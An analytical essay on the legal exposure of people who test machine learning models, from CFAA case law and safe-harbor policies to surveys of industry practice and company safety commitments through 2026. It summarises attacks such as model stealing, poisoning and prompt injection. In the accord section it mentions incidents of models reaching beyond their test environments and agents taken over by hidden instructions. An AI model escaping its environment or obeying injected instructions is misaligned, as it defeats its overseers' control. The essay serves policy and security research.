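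In model stealing, the tester trains a copy of a model on the service's answers to a large number of images. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who copied models hosted by Microsoft, IBM, Google and others this way, with more than 80% accuracy and for less than $3. Under the narrow reading, this is again not a violation, because the tester only sent queries and drew conclusions from the answers. There is also no damage, since the original model is unchanged. Under the broad reading, a court could decide that the tester had tried to reverse engineer the "source code", which breaks the first term, or had made a derivative work, which breaks the fourth. Siva Kumar and colleagues call this only "possible" because they thought courts would be reluctant to punish someone for inferring things from legitimate answers.

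These results depend heavily on the assumed terms. If the company banned attempts to make the service give wrong answers, evasion would also become a possible violation on the broad reading. Companies later wrote such rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading AI companies' policies prohibited things like "adversarial testing" and getting around a model's safeguards.

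The damage column also seems inconsistent. Siva Kumar and colleagues treat reprogramming as damage to the system's integrity, even though, like evasion, it consists of unusual queries that leave the model unchanged. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning to argue that evasion is damage too.

### Whom broad terms deter

Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that courts should adopt the narrow reading, and that this would make machine learning systems more secure. Criminals are unlikely to give up an attack because of a clause in the terms of service, but honest researchers read the terms and may decide not to test a system or not to report what they find. They therefore suggested that broad terms may be a legalistic form of "security theater". They also expected companies that could not rely on their terms to have more reason to build technical defenses.

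Some evidence suggests that researchers worry about legal action. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who wanted to study consumer websites in ways that would breach the sites' terms sued over the risk of prosecution. In 2020, a federal court found that the research wouldn't be a crime. But few researchers have the time or money to bring a lawsuit before they start their work.

The argument is convincing about criminal law, but less so about terms of service in general. Terms can help against real attackers by giving a company grounds to close a suspicious account quickly. The paper also reassured companies that they could still sue under state law, for example for breach of contract. That is true, but an honest tester could then avoid liability under the CFAA and still face an expensive lawsuit.

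### *Van Buren* and the question it left open

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) resolved most of the disagreement. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under section 1030(a)(2), and he was sentenced to 18 months in prison. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, a fourth appeals court had adopted the narrow reading, so the appeals courts were split four to four.

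On June 3, 2021, the Court overturned the conviction 6–3. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer, such as files or databases, that are off-limits to them. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his reason for using it didn't matter. She added that the government's broader reading would make millions of people criminals, including employees who read the news on a work computer.

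Siva Kumar and colleagues had correctly predicted a narrow ruling, for much the same reasons. However, under their narrow reading, a user broke the law only by also getting around a technical barrier. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can block access, or whether a contract or policy can too.

This could matter to someone testing a model. Suppose a service's terms completely prohibit customers from accessing its confidence scores, but the server sends them to anyone who requests them. If only technical barriers count, access is authorized. If contracts count as well, a tester who collects the scores to copy the model may have broken the law. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the rest of the opinion makes it unlikely that a company could use clever wording to make a breach of contract a crime. That seems right, since Barrett objected to letting the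 way private parties word their terms determine who is a criminal, but the Court didn't rule on the question.

After *Van Buren*, model stealing, model inversion and membership inference through ordinary queries carry much less risk under section 1030(a)(2). The decision didn't interpret section 1030(a)(5)(A), so poisoning someone else's live model is still legally dangerous. Justice Barrett did say that the act's definition of damage focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files. This supports the view that evasion causes no damage, but corrupting a model through its training data looks much more like corrupting a file.

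Companies can also still sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes a preliminary injunction that Amazon won in March 2026 against Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon's terms required agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, but Perplexity's agent entered users' accounts without identifying itself. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win its CFAA claim. This early ruling did not concern security research, but it shows that the meaning of authorization is still disputed.

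### The Justice Department's policy of 2022

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time that they should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. In its 2014 policy, the department had advised them only that prosecution "may not be warranted" for a breach of terms of service.

The full rules are in the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors. Good-faith research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify. The department also ruled out prosecuting people for exceeding authorized access solely because they breached the terms of a service open to the general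 public. For these services, the policy settled for prosecutors much of the question that the Supreme Court had left open.

The protection has several gaps:

- A company can withdraw permission with a clear cease-and-desist letter, after which the department considers the recipient unauthorized. Prosecutors should still decline a case of good-faith research, but a researcher who receives such a letter may well stop.
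- The policy creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court.
- It has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out. A company can still sue over research that the government wouldn't prosecute.
- The definition covers security flaws, which may exclude tests for harmful output.

The law was also unsettled for newer attacks. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney returned to the subject in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, which examines different types of prompt injection. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that cybercrime law does not cover indirect prompt injection, while other legal writers think that prompt injection violates the CFAA.

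Even so, a group of experts from industry, universities and government advised against a new law on hacking AI. In the group's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) wrote that such a law would probably be too broad, as critics had long said of the CFAA, and that malicious attacks were likely already illegal under other laws. They added that many organizations had already reduced the legal risk to researchers through disclosure programs that authorize outsiders to test their systems.

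### Contract claims and account bans

A company can also sue a researcher for breach of contract, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A tester who extracts confidential information could face a trade-secret claim, a risk that the lawyers Bush and Gray associate with prompt injection in *Prompt Injection Hacking*. Companies sometimes describe testing as hacking. Longpre and colleagues note that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

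An account ban is much cheaper for a company than a lawsuit, and can stop research just as well. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, without warning or explanation, while he was studying whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address.

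According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers respond by studying milder attacks or sharing their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already did such research, and Southen is a co-author, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. On the other hand, the discussions would have missed anyone who gave up the research entirely.

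### What the four companies offered testers

None of the four company documents behind the June 2020 passage seems to include a safe harbor for testing models. Microsoft let outsiders attack the detectors in its malware contest, but the contest didn't give them permission to attack its products. Google's standard terms, on which Siva Kumar and colleagues based their example, arguably prohibited stealing a model even just to warn Google that it was possible.

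Some of the companies may have protected people who tested their ordinary software. But even in early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that AI developers' safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta's was limited to security, and Meta kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues credit Google with a safe harbor in their text but not in their comparison table. They didn't assess Microsoft or IBM.

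IBM (2025) has a written policy, dated February 20, that is fairly generous to testers of ordinary software. IBM considers good-faith security research authorized, promises not to sue and waives any of its terms that conflict with the policy. The policy doesn't mention AI, however, and it suits some attacks on models better than others:

- Evasion fits fairly well, because a tester can demonstrate it with a few altered inputs, provided that IBM accepts a wrong answer as a security flaw.
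- Membership inference fits badly. Testers must stop as soon as they encounter personal information, so they might show that one patient's record leaks but not how many do.
- Poisoning a live model is probably excluded, because testers must make every effort to avoid manipulating data.

These limits are reasonable for a service that other customers use. IBM could still allow such tests on a separate copy of the model trained on invented records.

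### Safe harbors written for AI

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company wouldn't sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and waive any terms that prohibited it. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it suspended one. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

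*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed legal protection for research on any output that a company's policies prohibit, not just security flaws. It also opposed letting the company alone decide who acted in good faith. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its own safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the paper described the scope as somewhat unclear. No company can protect researchers from criminal law, which matters for tests that produce illegal images, so the paper asked governments for clear guidance on those tests.

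Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued to American policymakers that outside testers should be protected from legal action. Companies can also offer protection without waiting for a law, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they publish explicit permission to test and promise not to retaliate against people who report flaws.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, introduced a standard text that its customers can adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, customers that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action, to exempt testers from some restrictive terms, and to support testers if someone else sues them. The text also covers tests of safety bypasses and unintended outputs, which the Justice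 Department's policy may leave out.

HackerOne's framework applies only to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, the bank can authorize tests of the chatbot, but it can't stop the model's developer from suing the tester. The framework is also voluntary. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programs get the older safe harbor for ordinary software by default but have to switch on the one for AI. Switching it on doesn't change which systems are open to testing, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its most important model from testing.

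| Source of protection | Lawsuits by the company | Account bans | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | No protection | No protection | Covers only federal prosecution |
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | Protected | Mostly protected | Companies have to adopt it |
| IBM policy, 2025 | Protected | Not mentioned | Not written for AI |
| HackerOne framework, 2026 | Protected | Not mentioned | Each company opts in and chooses the systems |

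American states haven't filled the gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states. Four of the bills had become law by August, and none of the ten contains a safe harbor for security researchers who use an AI model to help them test other systems. Using a model this way is a separate issue from testing the model itself, and the bills don't make researchers liable for anything. But Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate testers. It prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as unauthorized, so a test done with the owner's permission doesn't count as one.

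### Why companies keep the restrictions

Companies have a practical reason for strict terms, since a researcher and a criminal may send a model the same request. Suppose a company's filters flag 1,000 accounts in a week for trying to write phishing emails, and 10 of them belong to researchers. If the company makes an exception for anyone who claims to be doing research, many of the other 990 account holders will soon make the same claim.

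Companies also want time to fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing to prevent harm to its services and customers, according to its policy as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions their work. This makes it easier to know who is testing its models, but it also lets the company decide who tests them and what they examine.

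Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the 2024 proposal, attributes the restrictions to companies' fear of exposing flaws in their products. That may be true of some companies, but the terms alone don't prove it, because a company worried only about criminals might write the same ones.

The practical reasons justify caution about promising not to ban accounts more than they justify keeping the right to sue. A company has to decide within hours whether to block a suspicious account, often without knowing who is using it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organizations could vet researchers in advance. This would help, but it would exclude people without such connections. A lawsuit comes later, when the company can see whether the tester reported the flaw, took any data or demanded money. A promise not to sue good-faith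 testers wouldn't protect a criminal who stole data or demanded money, so companies could have made it in 2020 at little risk.

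## Measuring whether practice changed and later promises were kept

Most organizations that use machine learning take a free library or an online service from a company such as Google or Microsoft and fit it to their own data. If the commitments of 2019 to 2021 changed practice beyond the companies that made them, these organizations should by now have people assigned to securing their models, use tools for that work, and notice when someone attacks a model.

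### The 28 organizations of 2020

The starting point is an interview study that Siva Kumar and colleagues published in February 2020. They interviewed the developer who led model building and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organizations, though at small organizations these could be the same person. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. The team excluded startups and chose organizations with fairly mature machine learning projects, so a random sample would probably have been less prepared.

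Even in this group, only 3 organizations said they secured their machine learning systems, while 22 said they didn't and 3 government bodies gave no usable answer. All 28 considered AI security important to their business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it, and only 5 had a working knowledge of the attacks. They still put conventional security first, and one analyst named phishing and malware as the top threat.

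The paper's numbers are slightly inconsistent. Its introduction states that 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools, while its results section gives 22 of the 25 that answered. The first figure is right only if the three government bodies, which didn't answer, also lacked the tools. Each organization could name only one attack that would hurt it most, yet the answers add up to 29, as does the paper's count of organizations by industry. This suggests that the team counted one organization twice or had 29 to begin with.

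These slips don't change the main finding, since the share without tools is between 79% and 89%. They matter a little because the larger figure is the one that spread. Microsoft repeated it when it launched the Threat Matrix, and called the 28 organizations "businesses", although several were government bodies.

All eight authors worked at Microsoft, which sells both machine learning services and security products. People talking to a possible supplier may be quick to say they need help. But the results were not flattering to suppliers, because many interviewees assumed that suppliers had already solved the problem.

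Sixteen of the organizations built their models with free frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, 10 used online services like those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and only 2 built their systems from scratch. Many security analysts expected the algorithms in the frameworks to be secure against manipulation, apparently because they assumed that the companies that released them, like Google and Facebook, had tested them. A customer of an online service expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms".

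Leaving security to the supplier is sensible with ordinary software, since nobody expects a hospital to check Windows for buffer overflows. But no supplier had solved the problem for machine learning, and the guidance from Google and Microsoft mostly told developers what to do themselves. If a bank adapts a cloud company's model to its own loan records, the cloud company can't tell whether the records have been tampered with, and the bank can't see how the original model behaves when someone alters an input. Each can easily assume the other is handling poisoning and evasion.

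### What the surveys of 2022 and 2026 add

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners 32 questions in an anonymous online survey. To learn about actual incidents as well as fears, they asked whether anyone had ever bypassed the respondent's AI systems or workflows, and if so, how.

Twenty-four people, or 17%, said yes. Their descriptions were less dramatic than that figure suggests:

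| What the respondent described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as a botnet | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. One of the poisoning reports was vague. In the other, workers whom a partner company had hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labeling. A security team that watched only for intruders would have missed this.

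The respondents seem to have judged their exposure accordingly. About half thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely. When Grosse and colleagues asked them an open question about the most pressing security problems, they mentioned attacks on machine learning 21 times, other security problems such as access control 35 times, and vaguer worries about data 52 times.

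Some of the confidence was reasonable. The most common argument for ignoring poisoning was that no outsider could reach the training data. One respondent's company collected all its data in its own clinical studies. An insider could still sabotage that data, but an outsider couldn't corrupt it by signing up for a thousand accounts and sending in false reports.

Organizations that had experienced an incident, expected one or had used AI for longer tended to have more protective measures. These measures included documentation and incident response plans, so having several of them doesn't mean that a model resists evasion. A single survey also can't show whether an incident led to the measures or the measures helped people notice the incident.

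The third survey is much smaller. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a ten-minute online questionnaire given to 12 professionals in security and machine learning. Five of them had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects they had worked on. The paper appeared in February 2026, but the team recruited some of the 12 at a conference in 2023, so it may describe practice from well before then.

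The same team tested two hacking exercises on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. In one, students had to poison a bakery's chatbot, which retrained on customers' messages, until it mistook one product for another. Nearly all the students had done hacking exercises before. Nine had learned about attacks on websites that way, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. This is evidence about teaching rather than company practice, though companies will hire those students.

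It is tempting to line up the three headline figures:

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 28 organizations | Do you secure your machine learning systems today? | 3 of 25 yes (12%) |
| 2022 | 139 individuals | Has anyone got around your AI systems or workflows? | 24 yes (17%) |
| 2026 | 12 individuals | Have you encountered vulnerabilities in your projects? | 5 yes (42%) |

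The first percentage measures defenses, the second incidents and the third weaknesses, so the rise from one to the next isn't a trend. The third is also a poor measure of practice, because someone who tests models for a living should encounter vulnerabilities even in a well-run company. It is very imprecise too. Even in a random sample, 5 out of 12 would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 72% of the whole profession, and this sample wasn't random.

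The samples also differ in what people already knew. In 2020, 5 of 28 organizations (18%) had working knowledge of the attacks, while 29% of the respondents in 2022 said they knew the subject. The increase may not reflect progress, because two features of Grosse and colleagues' sample would raise the 2022 figure. One of the online communities they approached was for users of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and nine people they contacted declined because they knew too little, had no exposure to the topic or thought it irrelevant to their work.

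The surveys can still be compared on a few points. Poisoning was the attack people named most often in all three, although each asked about it differently. In both 2020 and 2022, conventional security problems worried people more than attacks on models. In the two later surveys, concern was associated with knowledge. In 2022, people who knew about these attacks rated them as more relevant. In the 2026 study, people who had studied or worked in security were more concerned, while a machine learning background had no statistically significant link to concern, though with 12 people, one different answer could change that result.

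This last finding complicates any future comparison, because if companies teach more engineers about model stealing, more engineers will report worrying about it, whether or not model theft increases. It would be better to measure what organizations do. A researcher could return to the organizations in the 2020 study and ask again whether they secure their systems, how many people work on it and what they last tested. Even repeating the interviews with a similar group would measure change better than the two later surveys can.

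### Gartner's 30% forecast

In October 2019 the market research firm Gartner predicted that through 2022, 30% of "all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples against AI-powered systems. A year later, Microsoft cited the forecast as one of its reasons for urging companies to act.

Testing it would require counting all AI cyberattacks, and it isn't clear what counts as one. If the term covers attacks on AI systems, it includes stealing a password and copying a model from a server. If it also covers attacks that use AI, it includes every phishing email written by a language model, and there could be millions of those.

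The survey by Grosse and colleagues covers the right period for checking the forecast, although it wasn't designed to test it, and the result depends heavily on which reports are counted. Of the 24 people who reported an incident, five (21%) described poisoning or evasion. Excluding the nine whose answers said too little raises the share to 5 of 15, or 33%. If all 24 are kept but the two vehicle cases that were probably accidents aren't counted as attacks, the share is 3 of 24, or 12.5%.

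The same answers can therefore make the forecast look well off or almost exactly right. They also count people rather than attacks. Eight of the respondents had each seen more than four incidents, and the survey doesn't give the number of attacks of each kind. It can't confirm or refute the forecast, which was never good evidence of how common these attacks were.

### The promises of July 2023

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight new voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. IBM signed that September with seven others, and Apple followed in July 2024. By then, all four companies in the June 2020 passage had signed essentially the same text.

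Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, quote the wording item by item. Four of the eight commitments bear on security:

- **Red teaming.** Companies would test models internally and with independent experts before all major public releases. They would pay significant attention to weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-copying and societal risks such as bias.
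- **Model weights.** Companies would limit access to people whose job requires it, keep the weights in a secure environment and set up a program to detect threats from insiders.
- **Reports from outsiders.** Companies would offer bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, and would include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs.
- **Information sharing.** Companies would work toward sharing what they learned with one another and with governments, including about attempts to get around safeguards.

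This was a clear advance on 2020 because an outsider can check whether a bounty program exists and whether its rules mention AI, whereas nobody could check a promise of "product security investments".

However, the coverage was narrower than it looks. The red-teaming topics are mostly harms that a powerful model could cause, rather than attacks such as poisoning or model stealing. The July text also applied only to generative models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. For the September signers, the threshold was the company's own most advanced model. Read literally, neither version covered any product already on sale. Neither covered malware detectors, spam filters or face recognition, which were the targets of most of the attacks known in 2020.

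### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, such as whether a company has an insider threat detection program. They then looked for evidence in the 16 companies' own publications through December 31, 2024. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and no point if they didn't show this or if the search found nothing.

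Two of the authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which included terms with no exact test, such as "empowering" trust and safety teams.

Total scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, to 83.3% for OpenAI, with an average of about 53%. Scores on the security items were lower than on most others. Red teaming averaged 35%, and reports from outsiders averaged 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero on the latter.

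For the security of model weights, the paper gives an average of 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir's score, which is 0% in the text but 100% in the detailed tables. Removing Palantir's three points lowers the average from 22.9% to 16.7%. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the text also states that no company got full marks here and that only Anthropic reported an insider program. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight with either figure.

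The overall totals are a poor guide to security. Eight of the 30 indicators concern red teaming, weights and reports from outsiders. For the four companies of the June 2020 passage, they come out as follows:

| Company | Red teaming (of 3) | Model weights (of 3) | Outside reports (of 2) | Security points (of 8) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 73% |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 77% |
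| Meta | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| IBM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53% |

IBM's total score is average, even though it received none of the 8 points for security. OpenAI and Anthropic each received 7. IBM earned many of its points for reporting what its models can do and for marking AI-generated audio and images. Companies that made no audio or image models received full points for the marking commitment because they had nothing to mark.

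Some of the zeros look harsh. IBM got a point elsewhere for reporting on adversarial testing but none for red teaming, so the criteria must have separated two activities that most readers would consider much the same. Microsoft published its detailed account of red teaming 100 products in 2025, after the cutoff. Meta was then offering the weights of its Llama models for download, so it had less to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the White House asked the same things of very different companies, and they recommend tailoring future commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain.

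The scoring of bounties is also debatable. It gives one point for setting up bounties, contests or prizes and another for adding AI to an existing bug bounty program. A company that had done either could reasonably say that it now paid outsiders for reporting flaws. If either were enough for full marks, the average would be 50% instead of 34.4%, with half of the companies still scoring zero.

It is harder to say whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023, but the early signers may already have been doing more. Microsoft, for example, had set up its AI red team five years before it promised the White House that it would do red teaming. To measure the effect of the promise, someone would also have needed to score the companies in June 2023, before any of them had signed.

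### What a zero means

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have an excellent program for catching insiders who steal weights and still score zero because it hadn't disclosed the program. It may have had good reason not to, since the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each indicator on weights had been met by at least one company's public documents, so some disclosure must be possible.

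How much a zero tells an outsider depends on how likely a company is to publish the thing in question. Suppose a share *h* of companies have some practice, and each of those publishes evidence of it with probability *d*. The average score will be *hd*, and the chance that a company with a zero has the practice anyway is

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

If 60% of companies had an insider program but only a quarter of those mentioned it publicly, the average score would be 15%, which would look very poor. Yet a company that scored zero would still have a 53% chance of having the program, only slightly below the 60% estimated without knowing its score.

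Nearly every company that offers a bounty for reporting flaws in AI systems will advertise it, because a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. If 60% of companies have one and 95% of those publish it, a company that scores zero has only about a 7% chance of having one. The low scores for outside reports are therefore much stronger evidence against the companies than the even lower scores for weights, although the paper's summary emphasizes the weights.

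The points are also open to doubt because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. A company could earn a point by saying it had strict access controls, without anyone having checked them. The researchers did reject some claims, including one from Salesforce, which cited its bug bounty program without saying that the program covered AI. The scores therefore leave out unpublished work but include untested claims, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

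Still, a customer can't rely on a protection that nobody outside the company can see. A hospital choosing between two suppliers can't take a secret insider program into account, even if the program is real. The commitments were also supposed to earn the public's trust, and secrecy defeats that purpose. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition similarly urged President Trump to release the White House's unpublished testing framework.

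The reply is right about trust, but a low score still doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A zero means that no public evidence was found, and perhaps the weight security scores should have been labeled that way. A company could also remove most of the doubt with little effort. Wang and colleagues suggest a public report six months after signing that lists what the company did for each commitment, and they praise Anthropic for a web page that already matches its promises to its actions. For sensitive matters such as insider programs, an outside auditor could confirm that the program exists and is effective without publishing how it works.

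### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Outside auditing is the main new element in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). President Trump signed the accord on September 29, 2026, with the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft and IBM didn't sign. The one-page accord sets out four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

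The accord originally had no dates. Those came on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
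| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

Dates make a promise much easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the company texts of 2020 included comparable dates.

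The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan notes. The companies are to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, for now, help set the standards it is audited against. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards, which could eventually fix this.

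The accord also does less than the 2023 text for the security of the models themselves. Its four layers cover what a model might do, particularly in hacking and in biological and chemical threats. They don't mention stolen weights, poisoned data or bounties for outside researchers. The closest provision is a promise that models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, that wording followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments. An attacker who takes over an AI agent with hidden instructions could also make it access systems in unintended ways, so good controls might catch both problems. But a company could meet this promise by watching only for misbehavior that occurs without an attacker.

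The accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, follows the president in calling the approach corporate "self-policing". The signers acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the steps into law.

### The Paris Call

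Six weeks later, on November 9, a different group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which draws on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies. Microsoft is the only one of the four companies from the June 2020 passage among them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both this text and the accord. IBM signed neither. (Some news reports also counted Japan as a supporter, but it isn't on that list.)

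The signatories make three broad promises: a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, responsibility and accountability for everyone involved, and better information sharing, including early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down if something goes badly wrong.

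The most useful new idea is a public repository. Companies would publish non-sensitive results of their risk assessments there in a standard format, so that readers could compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. This would address much of the complaint about the 2023 commitments, because an empty entry in a standard form is much more informative than a missing result on a company's website. The evaluations are supposed to include malicious use and loss of control. A standard form could easily also include the success rate of prompt injection or tests of poisoning, but the published accounts of the call don't mention such entries.

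The repository may never contain much. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French president's office gave no timetable or penalties. The term "non-sensitive" also leaves each company much room to decide what to withhold. Google and Meta, which accepted dates from the White House, didn't sign in Paris.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a center for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the call, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". The record of the 2023 commitments only partly supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic could publicly document keeping nearly all of their security promises without a regulator requiring it, though they might have done the same work without having made them. IBM could not document keeping any of its security promises, and the commitments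 carried no penalty for that.
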